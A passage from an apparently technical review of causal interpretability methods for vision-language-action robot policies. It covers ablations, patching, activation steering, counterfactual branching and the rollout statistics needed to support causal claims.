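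The damage differed between models. In a separate comparison, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 80% of rollouts with an autoencoder applied to each position and 7% with an averaged one. SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA, succeeded in 67.2% and 66.4%, respectively. OpenVLA-OFT's collapse disappeared when Grant and colleagues kept the part of the activations that the autoencoder had not captured as they wrote the reconstruction back. Rollout success therefore depended on how the reconstruction entered the network, which $R^2$ does not measure.

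Adding a training objective that compares the codes of neighbouring positions made those codes almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.997 instead of 0.86. $R^2$ was still 0.97 or more in three of the models, but rollout success dropped in every model tested.

### Can recordings identify the features that matter?

Recordings can also be used to select features for rollout tests, which is less ambitious than predicting the outcome. Jin and colleagues compared three ways of ranking an autoencoder's features. They first used bends in the hand's path to locate events, such as a grasp or a release, in recorded rollouts. The event-aligned ranking places features higher if their activity spikes or switches at these events. The other two place features higher if their average activity is high, either around the events (window-mean) or throughout the task (task-mean). The baseline was a random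 selection of active features.

They then set one feature at a time to zero throughout a rollout, taking the top five features of each ranking in OpenVLA and the top three in π0.5. The average success rates at four of the layers were as follows:

| Policy and layer | Unedited | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
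| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, the event-aligned ranking clearly identified features that matter, and three of its five features account for nearly all of the drop. In π0.5's action expert, all three rankings identified features whose removal makes the policy fail, so the rollout results hardly distinguish the rankings.

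Part of the harm may come from the size of the edit. Zeroing a feature changes the activations in proportion to how active the feature was, so ranking features by activity selects large edits. To check this, Jin and colleagues weakened a selected feature to 60% of its strength and compared the result with equally large changes in other directions. In layer 17 of the action expert, weakening the feature cut success from 99% to 77%. An equally large change along a principal component of the activations cut it to 79.5%, and one along a direction picked from 64 random ones cut it to 89%. Much of the drop is therefore not specific to the feature.

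Size is a less convincing explanation in OpenVLA. There the features with the highest average activity did little damage, while the event-aligned features, nearly all of them different ones, did much more. (The test with matched sizes doesn't help here, because at that strength none of the edits changed OpenVLA's success rate noticeably.)

The recordings were less informative about what the features do. Jin and colleagues took features that scored highly on an event in one task and suppressed them in that task and in a different one. OpenVLA's success rate fell by 17.8 percentage points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. A feature that switches at the moment of a particular grasp may therefore contribute to many kinds of movement.

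A null result for a single feature can mislead too. Removing one feature from π0.5's vision-language model had little effect, however the features were ranked, but removing 16 random features together at layer 0 cut success from 97.8% to 8% on one group of tasks. Single features may be redundant, or their effects may be too small to matter until they add up.

### Changes that the success rate misses

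Single-step tests and rollouts can also disagree because the rollout measure is too coarse. A count of successes, for example, does not register a change in the hand's path if the rollout succeeds either way. Jin and colleagues compared the hand's paths with and without an edit in OpenVLA. Among pairs in which both rollouts succeeded, suppressing an event-aligned feature moved the path by 4.47 cm on average, compared with 1.84 cm for a random feature.

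Amplifying features in π0.5's action expert showed the same thing. With one feature at 1.5 times its normal strength, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average and still succeeded in all 30 trials. Jin and colleagues had drawn this feature at random as a control, so testing only the highest-ranked features would have missed it.

The effect of an edit also depends on how long it lasts, which a test on a single prediction cannot measure. On twelve tasks, Jin and colleagues zeroed a top-ranked feature of the action expert's layer 17 for different lengths of time, starting from situations in which the unedited policy had succeeded. The success rate was 83.9% when the edit covered the last 10 steps before the expected end of the task, 71.1% when it covered the last 30, 58.3% when it covered an earlier window of 30 steps, and 16.7% when it covered the whole rollout. They chose the earlier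 window because the feature was most active there, so the difference between the two 30-step windows may come from the size of the edit as well as its timing.

### A policy that looks robust until it moves

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, found a case in which the obvious interpretation of a single-step test was backwards. The study tests policies that learned two simulated manipulation tasks from human demonstrations. During training, random noise corrupted the object's reported position, and the policies learned to discount that information.

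To measure the discount, Malili took states from recorded demonstrations, shifted the reported object position by 5 mm in each direction, and computed how much the predicted action changed. The ratio of this change to that of a policy trained without noise is $\alpha$, which is 1 if the policy relies fully on the reading and 0 if it ignores it. The test changes an input rather than an internal activation, but it still measures a one-step effect.

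The policies could discount the reading because they had another source of information. A demonstrator steers toward the object, so in the demonstrations the position of the robot's own hand already indicates roughly where the object is. Malili calls this second estimate an anchor. If its error has variance $V$ and the noise in the reading has variance $s^2$, the best weight for the reading is

$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V+s^2}.$$

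On one task, the diffusion policies behaved as if the anchor were accurate to 6.5 mm. With 12 mm of training noise, the formula gives $42/(42+144) = 0.23$, which matches the measured value. Only 23% of an error in the reading reaches such a policy's actions, so the policy looks well protected if judged by recorded data alone.

In a rollout, however, the policy moves the hand by itself, so the hand's position reflects the policy's own earlier estimates. A simplified loop shows what happens. Let $x_t$ be the position of the hand, $y$ the reported position of the object, and let the anchor be the hand's own position. The policy estimates the object's position as $(1-\alpha)x_t + \alpha y$ and moves a fraction $k$ of the way there:

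$$x_{t+1} = x_t + k\big[(1-\alpha)x_t + \alpha y - x_t\big] = x_t + k\alpha\,(y - x_t).$$

The hand comes to rest at $x = y$ for any positive $\alpha$ that keeps the loop stable, so the discount slows the hand but does not change where it stops. With $k = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.25$ and a reading that is wrong by 10 mm, the hand moves only 1.25 mm toward the wrong position in the first step, but it has moved 7.4 mm after 10 steps and 9.8 mm after 30.

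Malili's rollouts broadly agree. In all 24 policies trained with noise, a constant error of 10 mm in the reading shifted where the gripper closed by more than $\alpha$ predicts. Of the 15 that passed checks set in advance, 8 followed the error fully and 7 partly. Three of those 7 were plain feedforward networks that also covered only 60% to 81% of the distance when the object itself moved, so their partial response reflects sluggishness rather than protection against the error. An edit that shifts a policy's internal estimate of an object's position could have the same kind of delayed effect.

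The discount also came with a cost in success. For diffusion policies on a task that involves picking up a can, Malili obtained these results with perfectly accurate readings during the rollouts:

| Training noise | $\alpha$ on recorded states | Success predicted from $\alpha$ | Success in rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 (by definition) | – | 100% |
| 6 mm | 0.527 | – | 88% |
| 9 mm | 0.354 | 76.0% | 75.8% |
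| 12 mm | 0.25 | – | 65% |
| 18 mm | 0.137 | 40.2% | 37.5% |
| 24 mm | 0.087 | – | 22% |

The policy in the last row looks the most robust on recorded data but fails the most often in rollouts. Even with noise added to the readings during the rollouts, no group of noise-trained diffusion policies did better on average than the policies trained without noise.

Even so, $\alpha$ predicted success accurately. Malili drew a curve through the four noise levels already tested, trained new policies at 9 and 18 mm, and recorded its predictions before running them. Both predictions were within three percentage points of the actual success rate. The single-step measure was therefore informative, but rollouts of other policies were needed to show that a low $\alpha$ predicts lower success.

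The amount of training noise predicted success equally well, so the result doesn't show that a low $\alpha$ causes failure. The curve also may not apply to other kinds of policy, since the relation between $\alpha$ and success was weak among the feedforward networks.

### Layers chosen by patching the first step

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, the patching study with the apple and the banana, provides the best case of agreement. In MolmoBot, one of the models it tests, the action expert connects to each of the vision-language model's 36 layers. At the first step of an episode, the researchers replaced the activations the expert received through one connection with those from a run in which the target was elsewhere. Patching layer 24 alone moved the predicted trajectory more than halfway to the other object ($E > 0.5$), while most other single layers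 had little influence. Patching a window of three layers centred on layer 24 moved the trajectory almost 70% of the way.

The information passing through these layers seems to be the target's location. When the researchers changed both the requested object and the layout so that the target stayed in the same place, patching any connection barely changed the trajectory, and $E$ stayed within 0.022 of zero.

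They then built policies whose action expert reads only the selected layers and tested each policy on three tasks, with 1,000 simulated episodes per task. Some of these policies went through the whole robot training, starting from the same vision-language model as the original. Others started from the released MolmoBot and received 50,000 more training steps.

| Layers the expert reads | Training | Pick up | Pick and place | Place next to an object | Average |
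|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | released policy | 62.0% | 57.4% | 21.2% | 46.9% |
| 23–25 | full | 57.7% | 59.2% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| 24 | full | 63.0% | 53.0% | 20.8% | 45.6% |
| 23–25 | adapted | 56.8% | 55.4% | 23.1% | 45.1% |
| 24 | adapted | 54.7% | 54.0% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
| 12 | adapted | 25.7% | 20.9% | 6.9% | 17.8% |

Reading three layers instead of 36 left the average almost unchanged, though the policy did somewhat worse at picking up and slightly better at the other tasks. The difference between layer 12 and layer 24 is still large when layer 24 is given the same adaptation, which yields 44.5% rather than the 46.7% from full training. A patch applied at a single step had identified a layer that supports whole episodes of reaching, grasping and placing.

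The rollouts show that reading layers 23–25 is enough for a policy trained to do so, but they don't show that the released policy doesn't use the other 33 connections. The researchers retrained every restricted policy, which could have taught the action expert to get from layer 24 what it used to get from elsewhere. If the retraining also updated the vision-language model, that model could have learned to deliver more information at layer 24.

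Another patching result suggests the released policy uses its weaker connections. When the researchers patched every connection except the strongest one to three, the trajectory still moved appreciably. The missing experiment is to cut the weaker connections in the released policy and run it without further training. A large drop in success would show that the released policy depends on them, even if a retrained policy can do without them.

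Layer 12 is also a weak control because it comes early in the network. In MolmoBot and a related model, the target's location becomes available in the text positions only in the middle and later layers. An expert that reads layer 12 may therefore lack the location because the model has not yet computed it. Layer 18 or layer 30 would have been a stronger control. The comparison shows that layer 24 is much better than one early layer, but not that patching found the best layer.

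The researchers argue that the restricted policies should have failed more often if grasping or placing used connections that the first step doesn't. Retraining weakens this argument too, because those phases could have learned to use the connections that remained.

They repeated the exercise with π0.5 on a real arm, letting the action expert read only layers 14–16. The restricted policy succeeded in 67 of 100 trials and the full one in 64. With so few trials, the true difference could be anything from about 10 points in favour of the full policy to 16 points in favour of the restricted one. They fine-tuned both policies and did not test any other set of layers. Successful trials took 26.5 seconds on average with the restricted policy and 34.9 with the full one, so the policies again behaved differently despite similar success rates.

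### When is a single-step test a fair screen?

A single-step test used to screen interventions before rollouts has to measure changes in the policy's actions. Variance explained doesn't measure these, and it failed badly as a screen in both studies of reconstructions. Running the altered policy on recorded observations and comparing its actions with the original ones would have taken much less work than the rollouts. A large change in the actions is a reason to expect worse rollouts. A small change doesn't settle whether the rollouts will be affected, though no change at all to the action or memory would.

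Single-step tests work best for comparing parts of one network that directly influence the action, at a moment when the policy is making the decision being studied. MolmoBot's connections fit this description, as do the output neurons of Rush and colleagues' quadruped, but not its memory neurons, which may affect behavior mainly through later steps.

Single-step results are least trustworthy when an edit persists and the policy's own movements feed back into the quantity that the edit changes. In Malili's policies, the effect can then grow from a quarter of an error to most of it. To test many similar edits, an experimenter can run rollouts for some of them, relate the single-step measure to the outcomes, and use that relation to predict the rest. The relation has to come from the same kind of policy and the same task, and the edits should last equally long.

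A screen can also miss effects, and rollouts of only the top candidates will never reveal the ones it missed. Experimenters should therefore also run rollouts on some candidates that scored low or that they picked at random, like the feature that made π0.5 lift the bowl higher.

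## How can an edit's direct effect be separated from the loop's response?

An edited rollout mixes what the edit does to the action with what the policy does about the consequences, and the action log holds only their sum. Let $h_t$ be the activations in an unedited rollout and $h'_t$ those in a matching edited rollout, taken just before the edit applies. The difference between the two actions is

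$$a'_t - a_t = \underbrace{g(E(h'_t)) - g(h'_t)}_{\text{edit}} \;+\; \underbrace{g(h'_t) - g(h_t)}_{\text{response}}.$$

The edit term is the edit's one-step effect in the state the edited robot has reached. The response term is the difference between the unedited network's response in that state and its response in the original one. When the constant push of 0.1 has moved the robot in the scalar loop to its resting point, the edit term is 0.1 and the response term is −0.1, so the log shows zero.

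Computing this split takes one extra prediction per step. The experimenter runs the network without the edit on the edited robot's observation and memory, without executing the resulting action. Any effect the edit had on the memory at earlier steps then counts as part of the loop's response.

The split describes what happened in one rollout. To find out why it happened, experimenters can also control when the edit acts and which states the policy encounters.

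### Computing the edit along a recording

The cheapest design is the recorded-path effect, in which the loop can't respond because nobody executes the edited actions.

This method needs only a log, which can come from a real robot as easily as from a simulator, and it scales well. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* used it for 144,768 patches in 26 scenes, though only at the first step of each episode.

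If the policy has a memory, the experimenter can either restore the recorded memory before every prediction or carry the edited memory forward while still taking observations from the recording. Suppose an edit adds 0.01 at every step to the running total of the scalar policy with memory, which subtracts a tenth of that total from its action. If the memory is restored each time, the edit changes every action by −0.001. If the memory carries forward, the change in the action reaches −0.1 after 100 steps. The difference is the part of the effect that builds up inside the network without feedback through the body.

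The design fails when the edit matters only in states that the recording doesn't contain, as with the halved correction $k$. Recording a few rollouts in which somebody pushes the robot partly fixes this, but the edited policy may still reach states that no unedited rollout visits.

### Branching from a saved state

In a simulator, the experimenter can save the complete state mid-rollout, restore it twice, and continue one copy with the edit and one without. The distance between the copies at each later step is the rollout effect from that state. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics simulator built for such comparisons. Its two branches have bit-identical histories, so any later difference must come from the perturbation.

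To capture a complete state, the experimenter has to save positions, speeds, contacts, the policy's memory and any actions left over from the current chunk.

Random events have to match as well. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), which generates training examples of recovery from failures, draws its random perturbations once at the start of a stage and reuses them in every branch. *CG-World* (2026), a dataset for world models (networks trained to predict how a scene will develop), reserves the label "strict counterfactual" for branches that keep such outside circumstances fixed. Giving both copies the same random seed may not be enough, because if the edited copy draws one extra random number, every later draw shifts by one place and the copies no longer receive the same noise. Assigning each draw to a particular timestep prevents this.

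*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether acting on a failure alarm helps a robot. The researchers saved the state of the simulator and policy at the end of each action chunk and ran 128,340 branches from 10,083 saved states. The branches changed the robot's actions and not its activations, but the same method would work for an edit to activations.

They first checked that a restored state continues exactly as the original did. In all 3,000 replays, the joint positions matched the recording exactly. They also ran a stricter test with the action noise switched off and found mismatched observations on tasks with simulated sensor noise, so they had to rerun the affected episodes. A replay check should therefore compare the policy's observations as well as the robot's joint positions.

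The branches separated outcomes that ordinary rollouts can't. In 14 of 66 failed episodes with OpenVLA-OFT, there was a saved state from which the policy had an estimated chance of success of at least 50% if it simply continued. The number rose to 33 when the policy continued after a short scripted manoeuvre in which the arm paused, sometimes let go of the object, and backed away. With the noise off, continuing could only repeat the failure, but the manoeuvre still led to success from a saved state in 31 of the 61 episodes that replayed exactly. Those successes can't be luck, because only the manoeuvre differed between the branches. For a version of the policy weakened by strong execution noise, the manoeuvre did harm, reducing the number of failed episodes with a state that gave at least a 50% chance of success from 51 to 41 of 87.

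Branching measures the edit's direct effect and the loop's response together, so separating them still requires the split described above. It also has the same problems as any measure of distance between rollouts, which can increase because of something harmless, such as a phase shift in a gait. The result can also depend on when a branch ends. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues normally gave each branch only the time left in the original episode. Giving branches a fresh time limit changed the result for 29 of 55 failures of π0.5, although they ran that comparison before correcting the sensor-noise mismatch.

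### Editing a single step

If the edit acts at one step only, everything after that step is the loop's response. In the scalar loop, one edited step of 0.1 puts the robot 0.1 off its line, and the policy then halves the distance at every step:

$$0.1,\quad 0.05,\quad 0.025,\quad 0.0125,\ \dots$$

These distances add up to 0.2, the resting shift that the constant edit produces. A constant edit is a series of single-step edits, each starting one step after the last. At any moment, the newest edit contributes 0.1, the one before it 0.05, the one before that 0.025, and so on, and the robot's distance from the line is the sum of these contributions.

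The same response also predicts the effects of other schedules. If the edit alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, the remainders also alternate in sign and sum to $0.1 - 0.05 + 0.025 - \dots = 0.067$, the size of the swing found earlier. With $k = 0$, the remainders do not decay, so their sum grows without limit under a constant edit of 0.1. One short experiment can therefore show whether the loop compensates for an edit or amplifies it.

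All of this depends on responses adding up, and with contact they don't. A gripper that can grasp a handle from up to 0.25 away will succeed after any single edit of 0.13, so each edit has zero effect on success and the summed effect is also zero. But the constant edit leaves the gripper 0.26 away, and every grasp fails.

Saturation also breaks it. Suppose the policy can't correct by more than 0.08 per step, perhaps because the neuron that carries the correction reaches its maximum there. After a single edit of 0.1, the correction never exceeds 0.05, and the distances still sum to 0.2. Under the constant edit, the correction reaches its limit after three steps. From then on, 0.02 of every push goes uncorrected, and the robot drifts away indefinitely.

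When a policy has memory, stopping the recording too soon can mislead the experimenter. For the policy with the running total, a single edit leaves distances of 0.1, 0.05, 0.015, −0.0075, −0.020 and so on. The first three sum to 0.165, but the later ones are mostly negative and bring the sum back to zero, which is correct because this policy cancels a constant push completely. Longer recordings don't help if the memory works like a switch. If the policy changes from reaching to grasping once an internal signal passes a threshold, a single edit may fall short of the threshold while ten in a row pass it.

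To test whether responses add up, the experimenter can double the single-step edit and then reverse its sign. If the response doesn't also double and reverse, the sum can't be trusted.

Rush and colleagues' brief kicks to the quadruped's memory were experiments of this kind. One kick permanently shifted the gait's timing, which is a response that never decays. Outside robot policies, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) changed the 192-number memory of a world model once and let the model predict the next 12 steps unaided. The change counted as a success only if the predictions matched a simulator's version of the altered scene on several criteria, including whether the right thing changed and everything else stayed the same. A policy study could use the same criteria to check that an edit is specific.

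### Switching the edit off

An experimenter can also keep the edit on until the loop settles and then remove it. While the scalar robot rests 0.2 off its line, its logged action is zero because its correction cancels the edit's push. On the first step without the edit, only the correction remains, so the action is −0.1. The robot then returns to its line.

Stopping the edit exposes compensation that no measurement of behaviour would show while the edit is on. The policy with the running total brings the robot back to its line despite the push, so the edit appears to do nothing. Once the edit stops, the robot moves as far as 0.165 to the other side of the line before coming back, which would not happen if the edited component did nothing.

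If behaviour doesn't return after the edit is switched off, the effect has been stored in the policy's memory or in the world. If the policy has no memory, the effect must be in the world, such as a cup that now lies on its side. For a policy with memory, the experimenter can use a simulator to give the edited robot the unedited robot's memory when the edit is switched off, and check whether that restores the behaviour. The mismatch between body and memory may itself create an off-distribution state, so a successful restoration is more informative than a failed one.

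Jin and colleagues' timed edits to π0.5 come close to this design. The damage from zeroing a feature for 30 steps often outlasted the edit. But when a grasp fails, we can't tell whether the robot was recovering when time ran out. Switching the edit off works better with steady behaviour such as walking, where the robot has a regular pattern to return to.

### Disturbing a quantity the policy may regulate

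The designs so far follow an edit's consequences. Powers's test for the controlled variable, which Kennaway used to detect control loops, examines the loop itself. The experimenter disturbs a variable that the policy may be regulating and checks whether the policy opposes the change. If it doesn't, the experimenter tries another variable. *To Mix or Not To Mix*, an article about evaluating psychological therapies, describes this step.

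For a robot, the test requires an estimate of how far the variable would move if nothing opposed the disturbance. Shifting the scalar robot by 0.1 at each of 20 steps would move it 2 units without correction, but the policy limits the movement to 0.2, a tenth of that.

Several variables often move together, and a useful disturbance has to separate them. For example, an experimenter can test whether a walking controller regulates heading or position by shoving the robot half a metre sideways without turning it. The robot will continue along a parallel line if the policy regulates heading, and return to its original line if it regulates position. Rush and colleagues' quadruped receives its sideways velocity but not its position, so it should continue along the parallel line unless its memory adds up the velocities.

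Friction, contact and the joints' PD controllers also resist a push, so the policy may not account for all the opposition. To measure their share, the experimenter can repeat the disturbance in a simulator while replaying the actions from an undisturbed run. Any opposition that remains comes from the body and the PD controllers.

Once the experimenter knows how strongly the policy opposes a disturbance, they can repeat the test with an edit in place. An edit that halves $k$ doubles the shift under a steady disturbance from 0.2 to 0.4, which shows that the edited component is part of the correction. Rush and colleagues ran a harsher version of this test, pairing pushes with ablations and scoring the results by falls.

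### Which designs detect which edits

No single measurement detects every edit. The table applies the designs to three edits in the scalar loop: the constant push of 0.1, the same push to the policy with the running total, and the halving of $k$. In each case, the robot starts on its line.

| Design and measurement | Push | Push, with running total | Halved correction | Possible on a real robot? |
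|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording: effect per step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | yes |
| Branching: final distance between copies | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Single edited step: sum of distances | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | only as an average over many trials |
| Switching off: first action afterwards | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | yes, in steady behaviour |
| Steady disturbance: shift it causes | 0.2, as without the edit | 0, as without the edit | 0.4 instead of 0.2 | yes |

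Exact branching needs a simulator that can restore a saved state. On hardware, an experimenter can copy the policy's memory perfectly but can only put the objects back by hand, so two attempts from "the same" position will differ for reasons unrelated to the edit. This variation can easily mask the distances after a single edited step, which are usually small.

Part of this is mediation analysis, which divides a treatment's effect into a part that runs through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. Here the edit is the treatment, and the later observations and memory are the mediators. The natural direct effect is the effect the treatment has when the mediators keep the values they would have had without it, which is the recorded-path effect with the memory restored at every step. Medical trials can't observe this effect, because a patient can't take a drug and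 keep the blood pressure they would have had without it, so statisticians rely on assumptions to estimate it. For a policy, the experimenter can compute it, because a network accepts any observation.

An edit's direct effect can be separated from the loop's response only if the outcome measured is the action. An edit can make a robot fall only through the robot's body, so asking how much of the fall was direct makes no sense.

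The division also depends on the state in which the experimenter measures the edit. In the halved-correction example, suppose both copies of the robot start 1 unit off the line. After one step, the unedited copy is at 0.5 and the edited one at 0.75, and their next actions are −0.25 and −0.1875, a difference of 0.0625. Measured in the edited robot's state, the edit contributes 0.1875 and the response −0.125. Measured in the unedited robot's recorded state, they contribute 0.125 and −0.0625, which add up to the same difference. The two methods agree for the constant push but not here, because this edit changes how the policy responds, so a study should report which state it used.

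An edit that lasts for many steps is also what statisticians call a time-varying treatment. If it can be on or off at each of 100 steps, there are $2^{100}$ possible schedules, and the single-step experiment predicts the responses to all of them only if responses add up. If the experimenter fixes the schedule in advance or draws it at random, edited and unedited rollouts can be compared directly. But if the strength of the edit depends on how the robot is doing, earlier edits influence the state that determines later ones. The strength and the behaviour then have common causes, and a plain correlation between them can be badly misleading. This problem, called time-varying confounding, arises whenever a feedback controller regulates the edit.

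### Edits regulated by feedback

Researchers developed such controllers to address a problem with fixed edits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) select neurons whose output directions match words such as "fast" or "up" and overwrite them with the same constant at every step. In OpenVLA, overwriting "fast" neurons moved the hand about 28% further on average than overwriting "slow" ones. But a constant strong enough to have a clear effect can ruin the task. For example, an arm steered upward can hit the top of the microwave it should reach into.

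Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, replaced the constant with a strength that depends on the error $e_t$, the difference between a target speed or height and the present one. Their PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) sets the strength for ten motion-related neurons to

$$\alpha_t = 4\,e_t + 0.5\sum_{s\le t} e_s + (e_t - e_{t-1}),$$

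limited to between 0 and 20. They also trained a second controller by reinforcement learning, separately for each task, which chooses a different strength for each neuron and earns rewards for both steering and completing the task. For speed, the PID controller's target was 30 cm/s, faster than the unsteered hand ever moved. The LIBERO columns below are averages over its four groups of tasks, and the others come from simulated pick-and-place tasks based on a second dataset, BridgeData V2.

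| OpenVLA with | LIBERO, mean speed | LIBERO, success | BridgeData V2, mean speed | BridgeData V2, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 14.2 cm/s | 71.4% | 16.9 cm/s | 40.0% |
| fixed strength of 20 | 12.3 cm/s | 1.9% | 25.2 cm/s | 14.9% |
| PID controller | 14.3 cm/s | 72.5% | 18.9 cm/s | 45.8% |
| reinforcement learning | 14.2 cm/s | 76.1% | 21.4 cm/s | 48.9% |

Babu and colleagues conclude that feedback preserves task success while steering effectively. The success rates support the claim about task success, but on LIBERO the mean speed hardly changed from its unsteered value and stayed at about half the target. Their other speed measure, which includes only fast movements, also barely changed. Steering for height gave similar results. The two controllers had success rates of 71% and 73.9%, compared with 27.4% at the fixed strength of 20, but neither changed the mean height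 much. On the BridgeData V2 tasks, the controllers raised the speed, but not to 30 cm/s.

The PID controller may have intervened very little. If the error enters the formula in cm/s, the first term alone reaches the limit of 20 whenever the hand moves slower than 25 cm/s. The controller would then have behaved much like the fixed edit that ruined nearly every LIBERO rollout. But it succeeded in 72.5% of LIBERO rollouts, so its strengths were probably far lower, perhaps because the error was in metres per second. A record of the strengths over time would show whether this is right. The second controller's training rewarded success directly, so its higher success rate may have nothing to do with speed.

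Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, regulate a reading from inside the network instead of the robot's measured speed. They train a linear probe that estimates a feature, such as the lift height or the type of grasp, from a layer's average activations $x$ as $\hat\xi = W\cdot x + b$. If the estimate exceeds an upper limit $\xi_{\max}$, they add the smallest change that brings it back to the limit,

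$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\|W\|^2},$$

and do the equivalent at a lower limit. With $W = (3, 4)$, an estimate of 7 and a limit of 5, the change is $(-0.24, -0.32)$, which lowers the estimate by exactly 2. An estimate within the limits triggers no edit at all.

This changed π0.5's behaviour substantially. In simulation, the share of rollouts in which the robot grasped a wine bottle by its base rose from 28% to 73%, while fixed edits in the style of Häon and colleagues lowered it to 3%. On a real arm, the share of grasps that took a full coffee mug by its handle rose from 14% to 74%. In two more real-arm tasks, the robot had to choose between a safe and an unsafe object, such as a banana and a metal fork for a blender. It chose the safe one in all 50 rollouts of each task, compared with 52% and 48% without the edit.

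The formula guarantees that the probe's estimate ends up within the limits, and Buurmeijer and colleagues claim no more than that. The robot still grasped the bottle by its top in 27% of rollouts even though the edit had put the estimate within the limits, so only the rollouts are evidence about behaviour.

Suppose a controller did hold the target speed perfectly. That would show that the neurons can change the speed, but not how much they normally contribute to it. Let the speed be

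$$v = v_0 + c\,\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the value written into a neuron, $c$ is its influence, and $v_0$ is the speed with the neuron at zero. A feedback controller raises $\alpha$ until $v$ reaches the target, whatever $c$ is, provided it is positive and the limit on $\alpha$ allows it. The final speed therefore contains no information about the neuron's influence.

The neuron's ordinary contribution depends on its normal activation as well as on $c$. Suppose two policies both move at 14 cm/s unedited and have $c = 1$. In the first, the neuron is normally silent, so $v_0 = 14$ and the controller holds 20 cm/s with $\alpha = 6$. In the second, the neuron is normally at 4, so $v_0 = 10$ and the controller needs $\alpha = 10$. Both controllers succeed equally well, so it takes an ablation to discover which policy uses the neuron to move. Setting the neuron to zero leaves the first policy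 at 14 cm/s but slows the second to 10 cm/s, so only the second uses it.

The controller's log can't be used to estimate $c$ reliably, because the load on the arm confounds the relationship between $\alpha$ and speed. When a heavy object slows the arm, the controller raises $\alpha$, so high values of $\alpha$ tend to accompany low speeds, and anyone who simply correlated the two would wrongly conclude that the neuron slows the arm down. To estimate $c$ properly, the experimenter can add a small random amount to $\alpha$ at each step and relate the speed just afterwards to that random part alone. The speed has to be measured quickly because the controller will start to correct for the added amount within a few steps.

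## How many rollouts does a causal claim need?

In a simulator that replays its random draws exactly, one pair of rollouts is enough to prove that an edit changed the outcome from one starting state. Claims about the success rate require far more rollouts, because object positions, sensor noise and the policy's own starting noise vary from one rollout to the next. A policy with a true success rate of 95% has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts.

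### The price of a small effect

Suppose the unedited policy succeeds with probability $p_1$ and the edited one with probability $p_2$, and the experimenter runs each of them $n$ times. Two error rates have to be fixed first. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. With these values, each arm of the experiment (the rollouts under one condition) needs about

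$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

rollouts. A fall from 95% to 90% takes about 430 per arm. A fall from 95% to 75% takes only 46, but one from 55% to 50% takes about 1,560, because outcomes vary most when success and failure are equally likely.

Testing 128 units one at a time for a fall from 95% to 90% therefore takes about 55,000 edited rollouts. Every unit can be compared against the same unedited rollouts, so running more of these reduces the number of edited rollouts each unit needs. With 2,500 unedited rollouts, each unit needs only about 300 edited ones, for a total of about 41,000 rollouts of both kinds.

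Small experiments leave wide confidence intervals. The full π0.5 succeeded in 64 of 100 trials and the restricted version in 67 of 100, which gives a 95% interval of −10 to +16 points for the change in success rate. "No significant difference" describes this result correctly, but it would also be correct if the restriction had lowered the success rate by 8 points.

To support the claim that an edit has no important effect, an experimenter needs an equivalence test. The experimenter chooses in advance the largest difference that would not matter, say 5 points either way, then tests whether the data rule out both a true difference below −5 and one above +5. They do if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between those limits. For 64 and 67 successes, the interval runs from −8 to +14, so the results don't pass. If both true success rates were 65%, the experimenter would need about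 1,560 trials per policy for an 80% chance of passing. If both were 95%, about 325 would be enough.

Percentages reported without trial counts don't show how uncertain a comparison is. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) compared two policies for flipping a pancake, which succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 trials. Assuming that every success rate was equally plausible before the trials, they calculated an 11% probability that the second policy is better. Ten times as many trials with the same percentages would leave hardly any doubt that the first is better.

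### Using the same scenes twice

Much of the variation between rollouts comes from some scenes being harder than others. An experimenter can remove this variation from the comparison by running the edited and unedited policies from the same starting scenes, with the same random seeds. The evidence about which policy does better then comes only from scenes where one succeeds and the other fails. We write $b$ for the number of scenes in which only the unedited policy succeeds, and $c$ for the number in which only the edited one does.

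McNemar's test compares rollouts with and without the edit on the same scenes, using only the scenes where one succeeds and the other fails. If the edit makes no difference to the success rate, either rollout is equally likely to be the one that fails. If there are six such scenes and the edited rollout fails in all of them, the two-sided p-value is $2\times(1/2)^6 = 0.031$, which is significant at the 5% level. With five such scenes, the p-value is 0.0625, which is not significant.

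How much this saves depends on how often the edit turns a failure into a success. The table gives the number of scenes needed to detect the same fall from 95% to 90%.

| Only the unedited policy succeeds | Only the edited policy succeeds | Scenes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 7% | 2% | 280 |
| 9.5% | 4.5% | 437 |

Pairing saves almost two thirds of the rollouts in the first row, where the edit only does harm, and none in the last row, where the two outcomes are independent.

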